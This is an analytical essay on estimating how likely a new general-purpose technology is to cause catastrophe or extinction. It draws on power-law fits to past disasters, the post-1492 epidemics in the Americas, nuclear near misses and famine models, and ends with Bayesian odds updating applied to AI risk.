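*C* is a constant, and *α* determines how quickly disasters become rarer as they become more severe. An event ten times as severe is 10^*α* times as rare. Steinhardt's curve has an *α* of 1. Hanson collects published values for many hazards, including 1.4 for deaths from tornadoes and terrorist attacks and 0.41 for deaths in wars. When *α* is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the largest events.

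One can also estimate *α* directly from Steinhardt's table. The standard formula divides the number of events by the sum of ln(*r*/1%), where *r* is the share of humanity each one killed. It gives about 1.4 for all 17 strict catastrophes and 2.7 for the 11 since 1500. If we start from 2% a year at the 1% threshold and extend each power law until it reaches the whole population, the results are:

| *α* | Source | Yearly chance that 10% die | Chance per century that everyone dies |
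|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Hanson's value for wars | 0.8% | 26% |
| 1 | Steinhardt's curve | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1.4 | All 17 strict catastrophes | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| 2.7 | The 11 since 1500 | 0.004% | 0.001% |

The record gives good reason to reject the first row as a description of all catastrophes together, because that row implies about four disasters since 1500 that killed a tenth of humanity, and there were none. The other three rows are harder to choose between, although their results for extinction differ by a factor of about 2,500. Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from two epidemics before 1500, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian.

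A power law may also be the wrong distribution. Steinhardt found that disasters killing at least 0.1% of humanity happened about 0.08 times a year, while his curve predicts 0.2. Perhaps historians failed to record many of the smaller ones, in which case the curve could still be right for large disasters. Or perhaps sizes follow a lognormal distribution, in which frequency falls faster and faster as severity rises, making extinction much less likely than the power law implies. Hanson acknowledges the same doubt about his own data, citing work by Clauset and colleagues. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes earlier fits of 111 types of distribution to war deaths that gave astronomically low estimates of the yearly chance of extinction.

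Even a perfect fit to past disasters would leave open what happens to the last survivors. Hanson compares two assumptions about the number of deaths *D* from a disaster of severity *S* in a population *T*. In one, everybody is about equally vulnerable:

*D* = min(*S*, *T*)

(His paper prints "max", but only "min" fits his description.) In the other, some people are much harder to kill than others, perhaps because they live in remote places or have stockpiled food:

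1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

The two formulas give nearly the same death toll for small disasters. When *S* equals *T*, however, the first predicts that everyone dies and the second predicts that half do. Under the second, a disaster would have to be 83 million times as severe as that to reduce today's population to 100 people.

Hanson estimates the risk of extinction from war under two assumptions about vulnerability, using roughly the observed pattern of war deaths for both. If vulnerability is equal, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If it varies, the chance that fewer than 100 people survive is about 1 in 500,000 a year, and the chance that nobody does is below 1 in 3 million. No past war came close enough to causing extinction to show which assumption is better.

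The pattern could break in either direction. Remote communities might survive almost anything that destroys cities, and a disease that kills its victims too quickly runs out of people to infect. But modern societies depend on electricity, transport, food and water supplies that can fail together, and Hanson thinks the collapse after a large disaster could kill far more people than the disaster itself.

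The same extrapolation works for technologies if we assume that the disasters they cause become rarer with size at the same rate as famines, epidemics and wars. If three of the 24 technologies had each caused a disaster that killed 1% of humanity, Laplace's rule would put the chance of another from the next technology at 15.4%. Extending this to extinction gives 0.15% with an *α* of 1 and 0.02% with an *α* of 1.4, both far below the 3.8% that comes from counting extinctions directly. However, three cases would be far too few to check the assumption behind these lower figures.

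## Counting epidemics spread by domestic animals and ocean ships

Blaming the world wars on railways and iron is doubtful, because the wars had so many other causes. The 24-item list contains two stronger candidates for causing a catastrophe, the domestication of animals and the three-masted sailing ship. People caught some of their worst diseases from livestock, and ships carried deadly diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, when the population of the Americas fell by about 90% in a little over a century. If either technology is to blame, the list includes a technology that caused a catastrophe short of extinction, and Steinhardt was wrong that no technology has caused a catastrophe.

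### Diseases from domestic animals

The traditional story is that early farmers lived close to their animals and caught measles, influenza, smallpox and tuberculosis from them. The evidence for this is much stronger for some of these diseases than for others.

Measles has the clearest link to livestock. The closest relative of the measles virus caused rinderpest, a cattle disease that vets have since eradicated. *Measles virus and rinderpest virus divergence dated to the sixth century BCE* (Düx, Lequime and colleagues, 2020) estimates when the two viruses separated. The researchers reconstructed almost the whole genome of a measles virus from the lung of a patient who died in 1912, preserved in formalin at a Berlin museum. Then they compared 51 genomes of measles, rinderpest and a related virus of sheep and goats. Samples of known age show how fast a virus changes, and researchers can use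 that rate to estimate when two viruses separated from the differences between their genomes.

Rates estimated from recent samples tend to make old splits look too young, because many of the changes that appear over a few decades are harmful and later die out. Düx and colleagues used a model that allowed for this and dated the split to about 528 BC, with a 95% interval from 1174 BC to AD 165. *Origin of measles virus* (Furuse, Suzuki and Oshitani, 2010) had put it in the 11th or 12th century AD. The difference of some 1,600 years seems to come mostly from the model rather than the 1912 genome, since Düx and colleagues got much the same date without it.

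The split gives only the earliest date at which measles could have become a human disease. The virus may have reached people much later, and nobody has formally shown that it passed from cattle to humans rather than from humans to cattle. Measles also needs a connected population of 250,000 to 500,000 people to keep circulating, and cities first grew that large around 300 BC. Farmers had kept cattle for thousands of years by then, so measles probably required both livestock and cities.

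Influenza is less closely linked to farming. Wild waterbirds are the natural hosts of influenza A viruses, but poultry and pigs often pass the viruses on to people, so domestication probably makes pandemics more common. The 1918 influenza killed more than 1% of humanity by most estimates. Virologists still disagree about which animals that virus passed through before it reached humans.

The case for smallpox is weaker. Its closest known relatives infect camels and an African gerbil, and its ancestor may well have been a rodent virus unconnected to farming. Tournier (2020), in *Pandemic Legion History More Complex than Previously Thought*, argues that smallpox and measles both emerged long after farming began.

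Tournier points out that the tuberculosis bacterium was already infecting humans before anyone farmed. Textbooks used to teach that people caught it from cattle, and the article Tournier was correcting, published the same year, still listed tuberculosis among the consequences of agriculture. A forecaster who relied on that article would have wrongly attributed the disease to domestication.

Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, reanalysed genetic data from the teeth and bones of 1,313 people who lived in Eurasia over the past 37,000 years. They compared the DNA fragments with the genomes of known microbes, and checked that the matching fragments had the chemical damage typical of ancient DNA. They found 5,486 matches, 3,384 of them with known human pathogens. They also sorted the microbes by their usual source. Infections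 that people catch from animals first appear in the samples about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago, whereas some that pass between humans appear much earlier.

That timing supports a link with livestock, but the increase came roughly 3,500 years after the 24-item list's date for domestic animals. Sikora and colleagues attribute it to the later spread of herding. They also acknowledge that animal-borne infections probably existed before 6,500 years ago, and one of their earliest cases was a hunter-gatherer in Denmark with a gut infection that deer and boar can carry.

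The method cannot detect RNA viruses, such as measles and influenza, and it is poor at finding tuberculosis. It also counts infections, not deaths. The researchers suggest that herders from the steppe may have brought epidemics that emptied parts of Europe about 5,000 years ago, much as Europeans later did in the Americas. If this conjecture is right, domestication may have caused an early catastrophe, though nobody can measure its scale.

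### The Americas after 1492

Nobody has found a census of the Americas from before Columbus, and the first colonial counts came after epidemics had already killed many people. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) collected 119 published regional estimates, which historians and archaeologists had based on tribute records, army sizes, ruins and other evidence. It then combined every estimate for one region with every estimate for the others. The median total was 60.5 million people, and the middle half ran from 44.8 million to 78.2 million.

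For 1600 they used six million, the median of several existing estimates for both continents. The population therefore fell by 54.5 million, or 90%, with a middle range of 39.0 million to 72.4 million. *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), the researchers' article for the public in The World, gives 56 million deaths, or about 10% of humanity.

This is a careful summary of the literature, but it has the same problems as the literature. The researchers gave good and bad estimates equal weight, and many of the estimates are not independent. Several of the Caribbean estimates rely on a report by one Dominican friar, from which scholars have derived populations as different as 60,000 and 8 million. An older estimate of about 41 million for the hemisphere's population in 1492 would reduce the loss to 35 million. The 54.5 million is also a fall in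 population rather than a count of deaths. It includes births that never happened, and it leaves out people who were born after 1492 and died in a later epidemic if others were born to replace them.

Historians also dispute how much of the loss disease caused and how much conquest did. Koch and colleagues think that epidemics were the main cause. Other new diseases have typically killed about 30% of a population with no previous exposure, and at least eight major ones reached the Americas. If each killed 30% of those still alive, only 6% would remain. Disease could therefore have caused most of the deaths, but this calculation assumes that every disease reached everyone and that the population never recovered between epidemics.

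The alternative is that conquest made the diseases far deadlier. Colonists enslaved people and forced them to move, fields went unharvested, and the sick had nobody to nurse them. Some researchers have blamed low genetic diversity instead, but Koch and colleagues report no evidence that it made the epidemics worse. Their comparison of epidemics fits the view that conquest mattered. Smallpox killed 20–25% of Iceland's population in 1707–09 and 30% of Japan's in 735, compared with 30–50% of Mexico's in 1520, during the Spanish invasion. Three cases with such rough figures are suggestive at most. The subtraction that produces the 54.5 million cannot settle the question, because the result would be the same whatever people died of.

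The dispute hardly matters for the ship, because ships carried the soldiers and slave traders across the Atlantic as well as the smallpox. It matters much more for domestication, which could have caused only the deaths from diseases that began in livestock.

### The Black Death and the wrong kind of ship

In 1347 Genoese ships from the Black Sea brought the Black Death to Sicily, and within about four years it had killed 30–50% of Europeans. This epidemic cannot be attributed to the three-masted ship, which came into use in the 15th century.

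The earlier epidemic is still useful for testing the attribution rules because it shows that older ships could carry a plague across the Mediterranean. The three-masted ship was therefore not necessary for epidemics to spread by sea. Norse sailors had even crossed the Atlantic in single-masted ships, reaching Newfoundland around the year 1000, but too few people made the voyage to create lasting contact. The three-masted ship made ocean crossings routine, and in the 16th century it had no substitute.

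The Black Death also shows how much the wording of a list can matter. The entry "three-masted sailing ship" excludes it, though economists didn't choose that wording for this reason. If the entry were "sailing ships", a forecaster could attribute to it an epidemic that killed about 19% of humanity in five years, which would pass every threshold below extinction that forecasters commonly use. Plague could also have reached Europe overland, though probably more slowly, so the ships would be responsible only for the deaths they added.

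The World calls the deaths in the Americas the largest mortality event in history as a share of world population. That is hard to reconcile with Steinhardt's figures for the Black Death, which include deaths outside Europe.

### Which thresholds the Americas pass

The world had about 500 million people in 1500, so a loss of 54.5 million was about 11% of humanity. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how quickly it has to happen:

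| Threshold | Deaths required | Result for the Americas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 10 million | Passes |
| 1% of humanity within ten years | 5 million | Probably passes, in the 1520s |
| 10% of humanity, with no time limit | 50 million | Passes on the central estimate, but the middle range is 8% to 14% |
| 10% of humanity within ten years | 50 million | Fails |
| 10% of humanity within five years | 50 million | Fails |
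| Extinction | Nearly 500 million | Fails |

Losses from 1492 to 1600 averaged almost exactly 1% of humanity per decade, which is too close to the threshold to be useful, but they came in bursts. After the Mexican epidemic of 1520, smallpox reportedly killed 30–50% of people in the Inca territories later that decade. If Mexico and the Inca territories each had about 20 million people, as many estimates suggest, the two epidemics killed 12 to 20 million, or 2.4% to 4% of humanity. Some places, such as coastal Peru, seem to have lost far fewer people at first. Even half of the lower figure would pass the 1% threshold, though the toll would fall short under the lowest population estimates.

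No plausible revision would produce a loss of 10% of the world's population within a decade. About five-sixths of everyone in the Americas would have had to die within ten years, when diseases travelled on foot and by canoe. A forecaster who uses a 10% threshold and a short window therefore counts no catastrophe, but may count one without the window. The short window is useful because people can adapt to a slow disaster in ways that they can't to a sudden one, though this distinction would have meant little to the societies that lost nine-tenths of their members over four generations.

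### How many technologies to charge

The attribution rules treat the two technologies differently:

| Rule | Three-masted ship | Domestication of animals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | No, because passengers passed on the diseases | Arguable, because people caught some diseases from their own animals |
| Necessary condition | Yes, for the 16th century | Probably for measles, doubtful for smallpox, no for tuberculosis |
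| Aggravation, at 1% within ten years | Yes, because almost none of these deaths would have happened then without it | Possibly, for the 1918 influenza |

Under two of the three rules, it is therefore easy to attribute the epidemics of the 1520s to ocean ships. Attributing them to domestication is harder, partly because they were smallpox, which has one of the weaker links to livestock. Attributing the same deaths to both technologies would also count one disaster twice. To count a catastrophe for domestication, a forecaster needs a different disaster. The best candidate is the 1918 influenza, although the role of farm animals in it is uncertain.

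The table gives the Laplace's rule estimate and the exact 95% bound for the chance that the next general-purpose technology causes a catastrophe. The right-hand columns use the 11 groups of related technologies, where animals are in the farming group and the ship is a separate group.

| Technologies charged | Estimate, 24 items | Bound, 24 items | Estimate, 11 groups | Bound, 11 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
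| None | 3.8% | 11.7% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| Ship only | 7.7% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 36.4% |
| Ship and domestic animals | 11.5% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 47.0% |

At a threshold of 1% within ten years, the evidence best supports the middle row. The bottom row is defensible if the 1918 influenza came from livestock. For extinction, or for 10% within ten years, only the top row applies.

These figures also depend on how long a trial lasts. If three-masted ships came into common use around 1450, the Mexican epidemic began 70 years later. The diseases from domestication took thousands of years to appear. If a trial covers the first 50 years of a technology's use, neither technology counts as causing a catastrophe, and the 22 technologies with at least 50 years of use give an estimate of 4.2%. If a trial covers the first 100 years, ships count but domestication still does not, and the 19 technologies that qualify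 give an estimate of 9.5%.

Counting by years of use makes both disasters look rarer. Over the roughly 50,000 technology-years in the record, Sevilla and Erdil's formula puts the chance that a given technology causes a catastrophe in the next century at 0.2% with no disasters counted, 0.4% with one and 0.6% with two. A forecaster can also avoid deciding whether to count the epidemics by starting the record at the steam engine, but this discards 97% of the technology-years. Anyone who excludes the epidemics because ships and domestic animals are too old to resemble modern technologies also has to exclude the centuries in which they caused no catastrophe.

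### Whether to blame the germs

Many people would not attribute these epidemics to domestic animals or ocean ships, because germs caused the deaths. Epidemics can also occur without ocean ships. Sikora and colleagues found plague from more than 5,000 years ago in western Russia, central Asia and Siberia. Steinhardt's list classifies such events as epidemics, as most historians would. And if carrying an infected passenger is enough to make a technology a cause, then the wheel, the railway and the airplane also helped cause later outbreaks, and nearly every form of transport would count as a cause of some catastrophe.

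Someone listing the dangers of the new ships in 1450 would have thought of shipwreck, piracy and naval war. They could not have predicted that the ships would help kill most of the population of two continents they had never heard of, by spreading microbes that nobody had seen. The first people to tame cattle had even less chance of foreseeing measles, which needed cities that would not exist for thousands of years. A forecaster who counts only the harms from a technology working as its makers intended, or failing in a way they understood, would leave out epidemics, the worst harm the ships caused.

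The main advantage of a base rate is that it needs no theory of how the harm comes about. A forecaster who excludes every disaster with a surprising mechanism also loses that advantage. Excluding epidemics because a pathogen did the killing would also be inconsistent, since almost everyone would count the disaster against biotechnology if a virus created in a laboratory escaped and killed 100 million people.

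The technology must also pass the aggravation test, because almost anything that happens after an invention could count as an unforeseen effect of it. Ships clearly pass this test in the Americas. Domestic animals may pass it in the case of influenza, but the growth of cities was a major cause of measles epidemics.

A better reason to discount the ship's record is that its circumstances were unusual. The peoples of the Americas had lived apart from those of Eurasia and Africa for about 13,000 years, and no population of remotely that size is so isolated today. *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (Clark and Sinn, 2026) notes that measles still infects about 90% of exposed people who lack immunity, but most people now have immunity from vaccination or past infection. Ships cannot cause epidemics like those of the 16th century again. This is a reason to expect fewer disasters of that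 kind, but it is little evidence of how often a new technology will bring a danger that its first users cannot imagine.

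## Deciding whether to include nuclear fission

The 24-item list leaves out nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms to release energy, although it has frightened people more than anything on the list. Physicists worried about an atomic bomb years before anyone could build one, whereas nobody foresaw the epidemics that ocean ships would spread. Adding fission to the list slightly lowers the estimated risk from the next technology, unless the forecaster also counts a nuclear catastrophe that did not happen.

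### Whether fission meets the criteria

Some economists call nuclear power a general-purpose technology. Vernon Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, discusses six such technologies that owe much to American military research and purchasing: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the Internet and the space industries. He says they had a pervasive effect on the productivity of American industry.

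Ruttan's own history of nuclear power gives little support to that claim. The first American commercial reactor grew out of a navy decision in 1950 to build one for a submarine. By the mid-1960s the industry had settled on two designs and stopped experimenting, and by the end of the 1970s worries about safety, health and the environment had halted its expansion. Electricity companies did little nuclear research because they thought of a reactor as another way to boil water. Ruttan doubted that nuclear power could make electricity a leading source of growth again. *Review article*, an assessment of his book on the same subject, found the book's research too casual to support its conclusions.

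Fission has trouble meeting the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, because electricity companies see a reactor as one of several ways to generate electricity. A reactor boils water to drive a steam turbine, as a coal-fired power station does, and customers get the same electricity. AI Impacts, a research group that studied countries resisting nuclear power, estimates that some of them accept losing billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year to do so. Even so, these countries still have electricity because they can generate it in other ways.

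To judge how general a technology is, Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining that it is removed and everyone switches to the next best alternative, then counting what disappears. Removing electricity would also eliminate computers, the Internet and most of modern biotechnology. Without fission, the world would need another source for about 9% of its electricity and would lose nuclear weapons, submarines that can stay submerged for months, and a convenient supply of some medical isotopes. A few of these have no substitute, but they affect a small part of the economy.

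The list's criteria favour leaving out fission. One could argue that having substitutes shouldn't disqualify it, since the water wheel is on the list even though people could also grind grain by hand or with animals. But fission would still fail the requirement of wide use.

### The cases for and against including it

Fission arguably belongs in the sample anyway, because it is the clearest precedent for a technology feared as a threat to humanity. A forecaster who lists two dozen harmless technologies and omits the one that nearly caused a disaster seems to be choosing the sample by its result. That suspicion is unfair if the forecaster borrowed the 24-item list unchanged, since that list was compiled to explain growth, but it is fairer if the forecaster compiled a new list whose criteria narrowly exclude fission.

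Leaving fission out is also a problem because its danger may be part of the reason it is not on the list. Fear of accidents helped stop nuclear power from spreading.

On the other hand, a class defined by generality should not include a weapon just because it is frightening. If fear were the criterion, nerve gas and engineered pathogens would qualify too, and lean production would not. That would be a different reference class, much like Freitas-Groff's threatening inventions, where fission obviously belongs.

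This second argument seems stronger, as long as the forecaster doesn't then present the 24-item list as a record of humanity's most dangerous inventions. Calculating the estimate both with and without fission is still worthwhile.

### Why adding fission lowers the estimate

Deaths from the two atomic bombs are easier to attribute to a technology than deaths from the 16th-century epidemics, because the killing was direct and deliberate. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014) puts the deaths by the end of 1945 at more than 110,000 in Hiroshima and more than 70,000 in Nagasaki. Other estimates bring the total to a little over 200,000, which is about a fiftieth of the lowest commonly used threshold for a catastrophe, 10 million deaths.

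Fission therefore enters the record as another technology without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule then gives 1/27 instead of 1/26:

| Treatment of fission | Laplace's rule | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Included, with no catastrophe | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| Included, with 0.3 of a catastrophe | 4.8% | Not defined |
| Included, with a full catastrophe | 7.4% | 17.6% |

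These figures assume that none of the other 24 technologies caused a catastrophe. If a forecaster counts the ship as having caused one, the estimate starts at 7.7%, and adding fission as a trial without a catastrophe lowers it to 7.4%. With the 11 groups of related technologies and no catastrophes, adding fission as a twelfth group lowers the estimate from 7.7% to 7.1%.

Including nuclear fission lowers the estimated chance that the next invention will cause a catastrophe, even though few people would say that nuclear weapons made them less worried about the next invention. The estimate falls because the calculation ignores near misses.

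A fractional count is meant to reflect the risk that fission carried even though no catastrophe occurred. If that risk was 30%, the forecaster enters 0.3 instead of 0, and Laplace's rule gives 1.3/27, or 4.8%. This is reasonable because a known 30% risk is more informative about a technology than one lucky escape.

People tend to use fractions only for technologies that escaped catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster would enter 0.3 for fission if it escaped catastrophe but 1 if it caused one. At a true risk of 30%, the average entry would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51, which is far too high. To avoid this bias, the forecaster has to enter a probability rather than the outcome in both cases, and ideally for every technology on the list.

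### Four near misses

The fraction to charge depends on how close people came to nuclear war. Four episodes are especially well known:

- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, reportedly wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who was on board, helped persuade him to surface instead.
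- **November 1979.** Data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.
- **June 1980.** A faulty computer chip twice caused American displays to show incoming missiles. The numbers on the screens made little sense, and the sensors again showed no attack.
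- **September 1983.** A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

Any list of nuclear close calls is incomplete. Bennett, writing on case studies as evidence about nuclear risk, says the known close calls are a biased sample because governments keep many records secret. He thinks a fuller list could still help set a lower bound on the risk, since the true number is presumably higher than the public one.

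Close calls are also hard to compare. Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, points out that a cooling pump in a nuclear power station either works or has failed, whereas crises vary by degree. He adds that it is often unclear which of two crises was more dangerous. He argues that estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still be useful.

### Published probabilities of nuclear war

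Hellman made such an estimate in 2008 by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to war. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he considered only crises involving Cuba. He identified three events that could have started one: the American missiles sent to Turkey from 1961, a threatened blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and a planned missile defence system in eastern Europe. Three events in about 50 years is 6% a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of that step at 33%. He put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that such use grows into a full-scale war at the same range.

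The product is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman compares this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power stations. He calls his range a lower bound because it covers only one route to war. But the estimates for the first two steps are based on three events and those for the last two on judgement, so the range is not a statistical bound.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) covers a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a launch. An alarm from one kind of sensor prompts operators to investigate. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the alarm, officials hold a more serious conference, and if they are confident enough, they refer the decision to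 the country's leaders.

They used American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 to estimate how often each step happens. They also borrowed Hellman's estimate of one major crisis in 50 years, so the two studies are not independent. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. The average chance of war was 2% a year and the median was 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed leaders would launch only during a crisis, the average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

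One of the most important inputs is the chance that leaders would launch in response to a serious false alarm. Nobody has ever done so, so Barrett and colleagues estimated this chance using Laplace's uniform prior, which starts from an even chance of a launch. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, although the model also omits many other ways a war could start.

More recent estimates come from judgement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar reports median forecasts of 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The 2100 forecast works out at about 0.05% a year. Participants had an incentive to be accurate, but nobody knows whether people who forecast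 elections well can also forecast events many decades away.

*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the nuclear risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, these are 1.1% and 17% a year. The war went on for at least three more years without nuclear use. At 17% a year, the chance of that was 58%, so it is little evidence against the higher estimate.

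We can turn each annual probability into a fraction to charge by extending it over the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949:

| Estimate | Annual chance | Chance over 77 years | Laplace's rule with that fraction charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low end | 0.02% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters in Hadshar | 0.05% | 4% | 3.9% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median, launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 21% | 4.5% |
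| Hellman, high end | 0.5% | 32% | 4.9% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | 0.9% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Hellman, before the war in Ukraine | 1.1% | 58% | 5.8% |

The rows describe different events, the superforecasters' row uses a much higher threshold than the others, and nobody thinks the risk was constant. But the table shows where a charge of 0.3 might come from. That figure is close to the result for Hellman's high end and to the lower of the odds Kennedy gave for the missile crisis alone. Even the row with the highest risk raises the estimate for the next technology by only two percentage points, because fission is one of 25 trials.

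### Whether near misses show safeguards working

Some people argue instead that a long list of false alarms should be reassuring, because every alarm that ended without a launch was also a successful test of the safeguards.

The American data illustrate both readings. From 1977 to 1983, the warning system produced 999 false alarms of the lowest kind and six of the more serious kind. A pessimist sees about a thousand chances for a mistake in seven years, while an optimist applies Laplace's rule to the 999 alarms and estimates a 1 in 1,001 chance that the next one leads to war.

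These two effects almost cancel. If there have been *k* alarms in *T* years and none led to war, the estimated yearly risk is the rate of alarms multiplied by the risk from each:

(*k*/*T*) × 1/(*k* + 2)

When *k* is large, this is very close to 1/*T*. Each additional alarm is another opportunity for war, but also more evidence that the safeguards work, so the number of alarms barely changes the estimate once we know that *T* years have passed without a war. For the 77 years since 1949, 1/*T* is 1.3%. Barrett and colleagues' model behaves similarly. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms, because the safeguards had passed fewer tests.

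How each alarm ended can change the estimate. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the warning with other sensors, as the system's designers intended, so those cases are good evidence for the safeguards. In 1962 and 1983, much more depended on who happened to be present, and another officer might have decided differently. Those two cases are not reassuring, for the reason Feynman gave about the shuttle's eroded seals.

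The safeguards' success in calm periods may also reveal little about how they would perform in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues explain in their appendix that when tensions are high, a warning from one kind of sensor can be enough for a high-confidence assessment, and officials may treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. In the main model, crises account for about half of the average risk, even though its inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in one. Almost all of the 999 alarms tested the safeguards under easier conditions.

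### What a nuclear war could do

A near miss should count only towards thresholds that the avoided disaster would have passed. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a poor guide to how severe that disaster would have been, because the bombs released 16 and 21 kilotons, while a modern nuclear war could involve thousands of larger weapons. Most of the deaths might come from hunger rather than the explosions.

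In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues modelled this in steps. Burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years. The researchers used a climate model to estimate the cooling, then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce. They assumed that international trade in food would stop. Three of their scenarios were:

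| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons, mainly the United States and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The most disputed step is estimating the amount of soot. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small nuclear weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to cause lasting cooling. Critics replied that the simulated area had too little to burn. The famine estimates also leave out many of the ways people might adapt, such as growing hardier crops or farming seaweed. Billions of deaths are therefore possible but far from certain.

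Even the smallest war in the table would pass the threshold of 10 million deaths without counting deaths from famine. The largest would kill most of humanity but leave about a billion people alive, with Australia and New Zealand among the best-fed places. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* therefore classifies nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. Barrett and colleagues are less sure, and say it could lead to the collapse of civilisation and even extinction.

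The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.074%, about one fifty-fourth of their 4% for a catastrophe. If the same ratio applied to the past, near misses that count as 0.3 of a catastrophe would count as less than 0.006 of an extinction. Laplace's rule would still give 3.7%, so near misses hardly affect an argument only about extinction.

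### Reactor accidents and the years still to come

Deaths from nuclear power need to be counted separately, because a reactor accident is a different danger from a war. About 30 people died within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. A group of United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, and some estimates for all of Europe run to tens of thousands. Radiation from the Fukushima accident in 2011 killed very few people, if any, but more than 2,000 deaths followed the stress and disruption of the evacuation. None of these figures comes near 10 million. A forecaster who lists reactors and weapons as two technologies would therefore add two trials without a catastrophe, and Laplace's rule would give 3.6%.

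The first nuclear explosion was 81 years ago, so if a trial lasts a century, fission counts as about four-fifths of a trial. Adding that fraction to the 21.3 trials on the 24-item list lowers the 95% bound from 13.1% by about half a percentage point.

A fixed length suits nuclear weapons badly, though, because their danger is closer to a state risk than to a step risk. Countries still have about 12,000 warheads, and a nuclear war remains possible in every year that they keep them. If we count the 77 years since 1949 as free of nuclear war between countries, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 56% chance of one in the next century. Much of that figure comes from the imaginary catastrophe that the formula adds to the record, but it still shows that 77 years without a nuclear war offer little reassurance about the next hundred.

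## Carrying the number over to AI

Forecasters know much more about AI than that it is a general-purpose technology, so they should treat the base rate as a starting point and revise it with evidence about AI itself. How far to revise it depends on how strong that evidence is and whether the list was a sensible place to start.

### Updating in odds

With the Jeffreys prior, the 24-item list gives a 2% chance that the next technology causes extinction. A forecaster can revise this most easily in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. The forecaster multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. With a ratio of ten, the odds become 10 to 49, a probability of 10/59, or 17%. With a ratio of one tenth, they become 1 to 490, a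 probability of about 0.2%.

| Starting estimate | Source of the estimate | Evidence ten times less likely | Evidence ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A doubter's prior of 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.8% | Beta(1, 99) prior | 0.08% | 7.5% |
| 2.0% | Jeffreys prior | 0.2% | 17% |
| 3.8% | Laplace's rule | 0.4% | 29% |

People who agree completely about the evidence can therefore still end up far apart because they started from different priors.

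Evidence that fits an alarming story can still be weak if it would also be fairly likely were the story false. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mentions a recent hack of the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, that relied on large language models. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a hack was 90% likely if AI will eventually cause extinction and 60% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which raises a 2% probability of extinction to about 3%.

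Ratios from different pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent. Three independent arguments with a ratio of three each would have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise a probability of 2% to 36%. But if all three rest on one assumption about how training shapes an AI system, together they may count for little more than one of them, which would raise it to 6%.

A ratio of ten is moderate by the standards of this debate. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. To move from 2% to 20%, someone would need evidence about 12 times as likely if AI causes such a catastrophe as if it doesn't. To move from 2% to 0.12%, they would need evidence about 17 times as likely if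 it doesn't as if it does.

### When the list is informative

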